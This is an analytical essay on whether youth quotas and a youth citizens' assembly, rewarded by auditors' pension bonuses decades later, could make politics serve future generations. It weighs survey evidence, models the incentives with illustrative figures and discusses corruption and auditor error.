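The case for youth quotas depends on how far ahead politicians look. In *Does it pay to think about the future?*, Lindholm, Rapeli and von Schoultz (2023) asked roughly 560 candidates in Finland's 2019 parliamentary election whether politicians should take more responsibility for future generations even if taxpayers must pay more now. About 77 per cent agreed, and strong agreement was most common among candidates under 35.

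This is modest support for quotas. The comparison by age doesn't control for party, and left-wing and green candidates were also more future-oriented, so a quota filled by young conservatives might have little effect. Fewer than 50 of the candidates won seats, and the survey recorded candidates' beliefs rather than budget votes. Lindholm and colleagues note that party programmes and bargaining limit how far politicians can act on their views. They also suggest, without testing it, that experience makes politicians focus on the present. If so, young members would lose some of their advantage as they gained experience.

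More encouragingly, candidates who favoured the long term neither won nor lost votes by it once the researchers allowed for experience and other factors. Politicians may therefore have less reason than they assume to fear that voters will punish long-term policies, but this applies equally to older and younger candidates.

### How much the evidence rules out

John writes in the chapter's abstract that researchers have found no relationship between age and support for long-term policy. In the body, he calls the effect "relatively small or non-existent" and acknowledges that in some countries a few extra points of support for green policy could be enough to change that policy. The description in the body is the accurate one, because the Swiss gap is a relationship, though a limited one.

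Studies that find no age difference don't necessarily rule one out. The meta-analyses of private patience, with more than 100,000 participants, are strong evidence that older adults are not much less patient, at least over the delays researchers have used. The policy experiments are less conclusive, because a survey of 1,213 people, divided between different versions of a reform, could easily miss a gap of a few points between the old and the young. A gap that small might be useful, but it would be a weak reason for giving citizens unequal votes.

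Evidence on climate policy and general attitudes to the future weakly supports the first half of the proxy claim, that young people look further ahead. Studies that isolate the effect of delay give it little support.

### From decades to centuries

Even if younger people strongly supported longer-term policy, and empowering them made states plan twenty years further ahead, someone born in 2300 would still be far outside their planning horizon. Barnfield's youngest participants were markedly less willing to choose benefits 100 years away than benefits 65 years away, so even they do not treat everyone beyond their own lifetimes alike.

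There is slight evidence that younger people care more in principle about people in the far future. A reader replying to MacAskill's post described a study, unpublished at the time, in which about 500 people chose between saving one person now and saving up to a million people 500 years from now. Older participants gave much less moral weight to the future. But people give up nothing by answering such a question, and another reader warned that surveys of this kind mostly measure the views people like to express.

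MacAskill's own answer relies on nearer dangers that threaten both the young and the unborn. He initially assumed that a longer political horizon would help with very long-term outcomes, "though only weakly so". The dangers he had in mind were catastrophes from technologies that would arrive in the coming decades, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology. Based on what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death, he calculated that the United States should be willing to spend over $1 trillion to lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If governments spend far less, short-sighted politics is a plausible reason.

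But the calculation counts only the lives of people alive today, many of whom are middle-aged. A 55-year-old can expect to live through most of the next 25 years, and so has nearly as much reason as a 40-year-old to want protection from a disaster in that time. Moving power from 55-year-olds to 40-year-olds would make the most difference for dangers that arrive later, perhaps 30 to 45 years from now.

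## A youth assembly rewarded by later generations

John's youth assembly relies on the prediction that most people in their thirties will still be alive in thirty years. That is safer than assuming that its members are more far-sighted than older people, and the proposal does not need that assumption.

### How the assembly would work

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss a question and advise the government. A futures assembly is a permanent version with a mandate to represent future generations. In John's version, the Youth Futures Assembly, only eligible voters under 40, or perhaps under a lower age limit, could be members. The lottery would be stratified so that groups such as women and rural voters held seats in proportion to their numbers.

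John's companion paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, describes how such an assembly would work, although its members would be drawn from the whole population. The assembly would have 100 to 600 members, depending on the size of the country. They would earn about as much as legislators and serve a single term of three to five years, spending roughly the first year learning from experts and judging the work of an earlier assembly. Archivists would record each assembly's decisions for its successors.

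Members would not have to run for re-election or please donors. Expert advice should also reduce doubts about whether a policy will work. Jacobs and Matthews found that such doubts are a major reason people turn down distant benefits.

The assembly could not pass or block laws. The legislature would have to read its reports and reply to them, and wide publicity would make them awkward to ignore. John would not give the assembly stronger powers for now, because he thinks governments usually abolish future-focused bodies for having too much formal power. John and MacAskill cite Israel's commissioner for future generations (2001 to 2006) and Hungary's (2008 to 2012). For the same reason, they limit their other immediate proposals to government research institutes and reports on the long-run effects of new laws, and leave a separate legislative house for future generations to later decades.

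But a body with weak powers can still be abolished. The US Office of Technology Assessment only gave advice, and 91 per cent of congressional staff in a 1990 study considered its reports useful or very useful, but Congress abolished it in 1995, after 23 years. None of these three bodies lasted long enough to pay a bonus after thirty years.

### Whether a mandate is enough

John thinks members might serve future generations simply because it was their job. Ireland set up a 100-member citizens' assembly in 2016, whose work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion and did much to shape the country's climate plan. In Climate Assembly UK, 98 per cent of members said they had understood almost everything others in their group said, and 94 per cent felt respected by people who disagreed with them. Together these cases show that ordinary citizens can discuss difficult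 subjects well and influence a government, but not that they would put future people's interests ahead of their own.

In a more relevant 2012 survey, Reiko Aoki and Rhema Vaithianathan asked Japanese parents to vote on behalf of their children, and a sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one. This suggests that people take voting on someone else's behalf seriously. But these parents knew and loved the children they were voting for, and the party they switched to was not necessarily more far-sighted. The majority who didn't switch may already have been voting with their children in mind, or may have ignored the instruction.

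John accepts that a mandate may not be enough, since members could be impatient, or powerful interests could win them over. The companion paper also concedes that there is only limited evidence that political actors follow the rules of their institutions.

### A bonus thirty years later

Setälä (2024) argues in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that representation of future generations will probably remain inadequate because it lacks the accountability that exists between living people and their representatives. John tries to fill this gap with retrospective accountability. In the simple version, auditors meet thirty years later and set the assembly members' pension bonuses according to how well the members served future people.

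How much such a bonus would motivate someone depends on their age. Suppose it is worth £100,000, members discount money by 3 per cent a year, and the scheme has a 60 per cent chance of surviving until the payment is due. These figures are invented, as are the chances of living another thirty years:

| | Member aged 35 | Member aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of £1 after 30 years of discounting | £0.41 | £0.41 |
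| Chance that the scheme survives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the member lives to be paid | 85% | 10% |
| Value today of a £100,000 bonus | about £21,000 | about £2,500 |

The bonus is worth more than eight times as much to the younger member, which is John's main reason for choosing the young.

If the auditors judge the assembly as a whole, though, the incentive to work hard is worth much less than £21,000, because one member among 300 has little influence on its advice. If her efforts raise the chance of a bonus by one percentage point, they earn her the equivalent of £210 today. That might still affect how she votes, because voting for far-sighted advice requires little of her. But it is a poor reward for months of study or for turning down a well-paid job with a company that the advice would harm.

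### Auditors who are audited in turn

The simple version gives members a reason to consider only the next thirty years. Auditors in 2060 might reward an assembly that had made 2060 comfortable by using up resources that people would need in 2090. John therefore prefers iterated retrospective accountability, in which each assembly audits the one from thirty years before. The assembly of 2060 would judge the assembly of 2030, and the assembly of 2090 would judge the 2060 assembly on both its policies and its verdict. To earn their bonus, the members in 2030 would have to consider what people in 2090 will approve of, because their auditors will be trying to please those people.

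The companion paper examines two forms of this chain. In one, which John calls the Final Tribunal of Justice, everyone knows which auditors will be the last. Nobody will pay those auditors for judging fairly, so they will do it only if they want to. If the assembly before them doubts that they will, it has no financial reason to judge fairly either, and the same doubt can spread back to the first assembly. If everyone trusts the last auditors, each earlier assembly has a financial reason to judge fairly. John thinks such trust could be reasonable, since jurors generally do their job without a bonus.

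In the other form, Infinite Justice, the chain has no known end. The scheme might collapse at any time, but each assembly thinks it likely enough that others will follow. The economist Charlotte Siegmann proves that far-sighted behaviour can then be an equilibrium, meaning that no assembly gains by abandoning it alone. The key condition is γ < 1 − δ, where γ is the benefit an auditor gets from handing one unit of money to predecessors, perhaps from the pleasure of generosity. The discount δ is the share of a future payment's value that an auditor loses to impatience and the risks of death and repeal, so one unit of future bonus is worth 1 − δ today. For the 35-year-old in the example, 1 − δ is 0.21.

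One way to reconstruct the reasoning is to suppose that γ is 0.1 and that the effort and unpopularity of giving far-sighted advice are as bad for each member as losing £10,000.

1. A bonus for good policy must be worth at least £10,000 to members today. Since they value each future pound at 21p, it has to be about £48,000.
2. Auditors enjoy paying this bonus even to people who don't deserve it, and the pleasure is worth £4,800 to them. To stop them, the scheme needs another bonus, for judging fairly, that is worth more than £4,800 today. About £23,000 is enough.
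3. The next auditors would also enjoy paying the £23,000 to people who had judged unfairly. They would gain £2,300 from doing so but lose their own bonus for fair judging, which is worth about £4,800 to them, so they refuse.

The last step works because γ is smaller than 1 − δ. In an assembly of 65-year-olds, 1 − δ would be only 0.025, so each bonus for fair judging would have to be about four times the previous one, which no state could credibly promise. John assumes that people value their own money at least several times as much as a stranger's. With these figures, the 35-year-olds would need to value their own money nearly five times as much, and the 65-year-olds about forty times.

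### Auditors who pay everyone

When the condition holds, an honest chain can sustain itself, but so can a corrupt one in which every assembly rewards its predecessors regardless of what they did and expects the same treatment. John gives three reasons for expecting honesty. People tend to follow the norms of their office. Members would learn only the honest rules when they joined, so they would expect others to follow them. And a sensible state would abolish a corrupt assembly, so its members would lose their bonuses.

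The threat of repeal is less convincing than the other two reasons. It works only if a legislature would object to short-sighted advice, but the assembly is needed because legislatures are short-sighted. John also suggests that special auditors should still judge and pay former members after a repeal, so that members can trust the promise of a bonus. A corrupt assembly would then fear repeal only if it expected those auditors to refuse payment. Like the final tribunal, the auditors would have no bonus of their own to keep them honest. Nobody has tried such a scheme, and John says that without small-scale experiments it is hard to know how well it would work.

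In 2020, the physicist Jess Riedel criticised John and MacAskill's proposals using public choice theory, which studies how officials and interest groups pursue their own ends in politics. He asked how they would stop vested interests from capturing the new research bodies, and why a citizens' assembly with a mandate but no enforcement or feedback would benefit future people. He also worried that opponents would use reports on long-run effects to block projects for short-term reasons. John found this objection especially hard to answer. He replied that the assembly was meant to remove obstacles such as elections and party conflict, and that its members would already care somewhat about the future.

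A delayed bonus is a better answer to Riedel's question about the assembly, because it adds the feedback that he found missing. But it also gives former members, who would mostly be in their sixties and waiting for a large payment, a reason to influence the auditors. If they secretly offered the auditors a quarter of it, γ would rise to at least 0.25, above the limit of 0.21, and honest judging would no longer be in the auditors' financial interest. The scheme would need strict rules against such deals, enforced by someone outside the chain.

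### Judging what caused what

Honest auditors could still make mistakes. A reviewer of John's companion paper cited the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who argue that voters punish governments for events such as shark attacks that no government caused. John replies that the most important finding in this literature failed to replicate, and that auditors would be much better informed than voters because they would have archives, experts and plenty of time to study the record.

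Even so, the auditors would have a harder job than voters in one respect. A government carries out its own policies, but this assembly only gives advice, which the legislature may ignore or follow in part. Auditors who find that flood damage fell between 2030 and 2060 must work out whether the assembly's report contributed. Siegmann allows for cases where auditors can't tell whether earlier policy was short-sighted, and in those cases the earlier assembly still receives its policy bonus. On the reconstruction above, if auditors could tell only half the time, that bonus would have to double to about £96,000.

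Luck is another difficulty. An assembly might recommend a large stock of vaccines for a pandemic that never comes. Auditors who judge by results would see wasted money, even though the recommendation might have been a sensible precaution given what the assembly knew at the time. John doesn't choose between judging by results and judging by what the assembly knew. Judging by results is easier, but it would discourage members from preparing for unlikely disasters, which are among the main things a futures assembly should consider.

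### Whether the members need to be young

John's second reason for an assembly of the young is more speculative. Group discussion builds empathy and solidarity, so members might come to see themselves as representatives of their generation and support its long-term interests. But they might equally unite around more immediate concerns, such as cheaper rent or student debt relief.

An age limit would also weaken the assembly's main source of influence. John and MacAskill say that governments would find a futures assembly hard to ignore because its advice would have nearly the authority of a consensus among the whole population. An assembly that excludes everyone over 40 would lack that authority, and older voters would have less reason to complain when the government ignored it. The exclusion raises less of a fairness problem than extra votes for the young, because the assembly only gives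 advice.

The companion paper treats an age limit as one option among several. The state could instead choose parents as members and later reward their children, or reward members after death by supporting their projects or communities. Suppose the £100,000 bonus went to the heirs of members who died, and members valued that half as much as receiving it themselves. The 65-year-old would then value the bonus at about £13,600 and the 35-year-old at about £22,900, a much smaller gap than before.

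Shorter intervals would help older members even more. If auditors met after ten years, with the same annual discounting and risk of repeal, a 65-year-old with an 80 per cent chance of reaching 75 would value the bonus at about £50,000. With more links, the chain could in principle reach just as far into the future. But ten years is often too soon to tell whether a long-term policy has worked.

There is a better case for young auditors. Anyone under 40 in 2060 would have been about ten or younger, or not yet born, when the 2030 assembly gave its advice. An all-age assembly in 2060 would include many people who were voters in 2030 and may have benefited from a short-sighted decision. The state could get this advantage by limiting only the auditors' age, but in the iterated version the auditors are also the next policymakers, so the limit would apply to both roles.

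### Betting on later verdicts

In a reply to MacAskill's post *Age-Weighted Voting*, Paul Christiano suggested a cheaper way to use the judgement of later generations. Pollsters would regularly ask the public about decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier, for example whether the country had done too much or too little about climate change. People could then use prediction markets to bet on the results of future surveys, and the prices would show how likely traders think each result is. In 2026, an opponent of a policy could point out that traders expect people in 2046 to call it a mistake. Christiano thought a philanthropist could start this for a few million dollars.

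Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* presents this as an answer to the general problem that people can easily claim their own agenda is good for future generations when nobody can check. Traders lose money if they guess wrong, which gives them a reason to be honest that survey respondents lack. One reader of MacAskill's post worried that respondents would use their answers about the past to move the markets and so influence current policy. Most respondents would also have spent little time on the question, whereas John's auditors would study it for months.

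Christiano's proposal is much easier to try, since it needs no legislation and its organisers could start with next year's survey and gradually lengthen the delay. However, a market price gives politicians information but no reason to act on it. The two ideas could work together, because an assembly that wanted to please auditors in 2060 would benefit from a forecast of their views.

### How far ahead the chain can reach

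At the end of the companion paper, John says his mechanism might lead people to act with the next 100 to 1,000 years in view but is very unlikely to do so for the next million. Even a thousand years looks optimistic. If the assembly had a 60 per cent chance of surviving each thirty-year period, as in the example, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The incentives could still work for the first few assemblies, but members who expected the chain to break fairly soon would have little reason to consider what people will want in a thousand years.

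John thinks this matters less where the interests of nearer and more distant generations are the same, as they mostly are on human survival, knowledge and the environment. Where they differ, he expects the scheme to fail people in the far future. If a store of nuclear waste will stay sealed for 5,000 years and then leak, no auditor in the chain is likely to reduce anyone's bonus for it.
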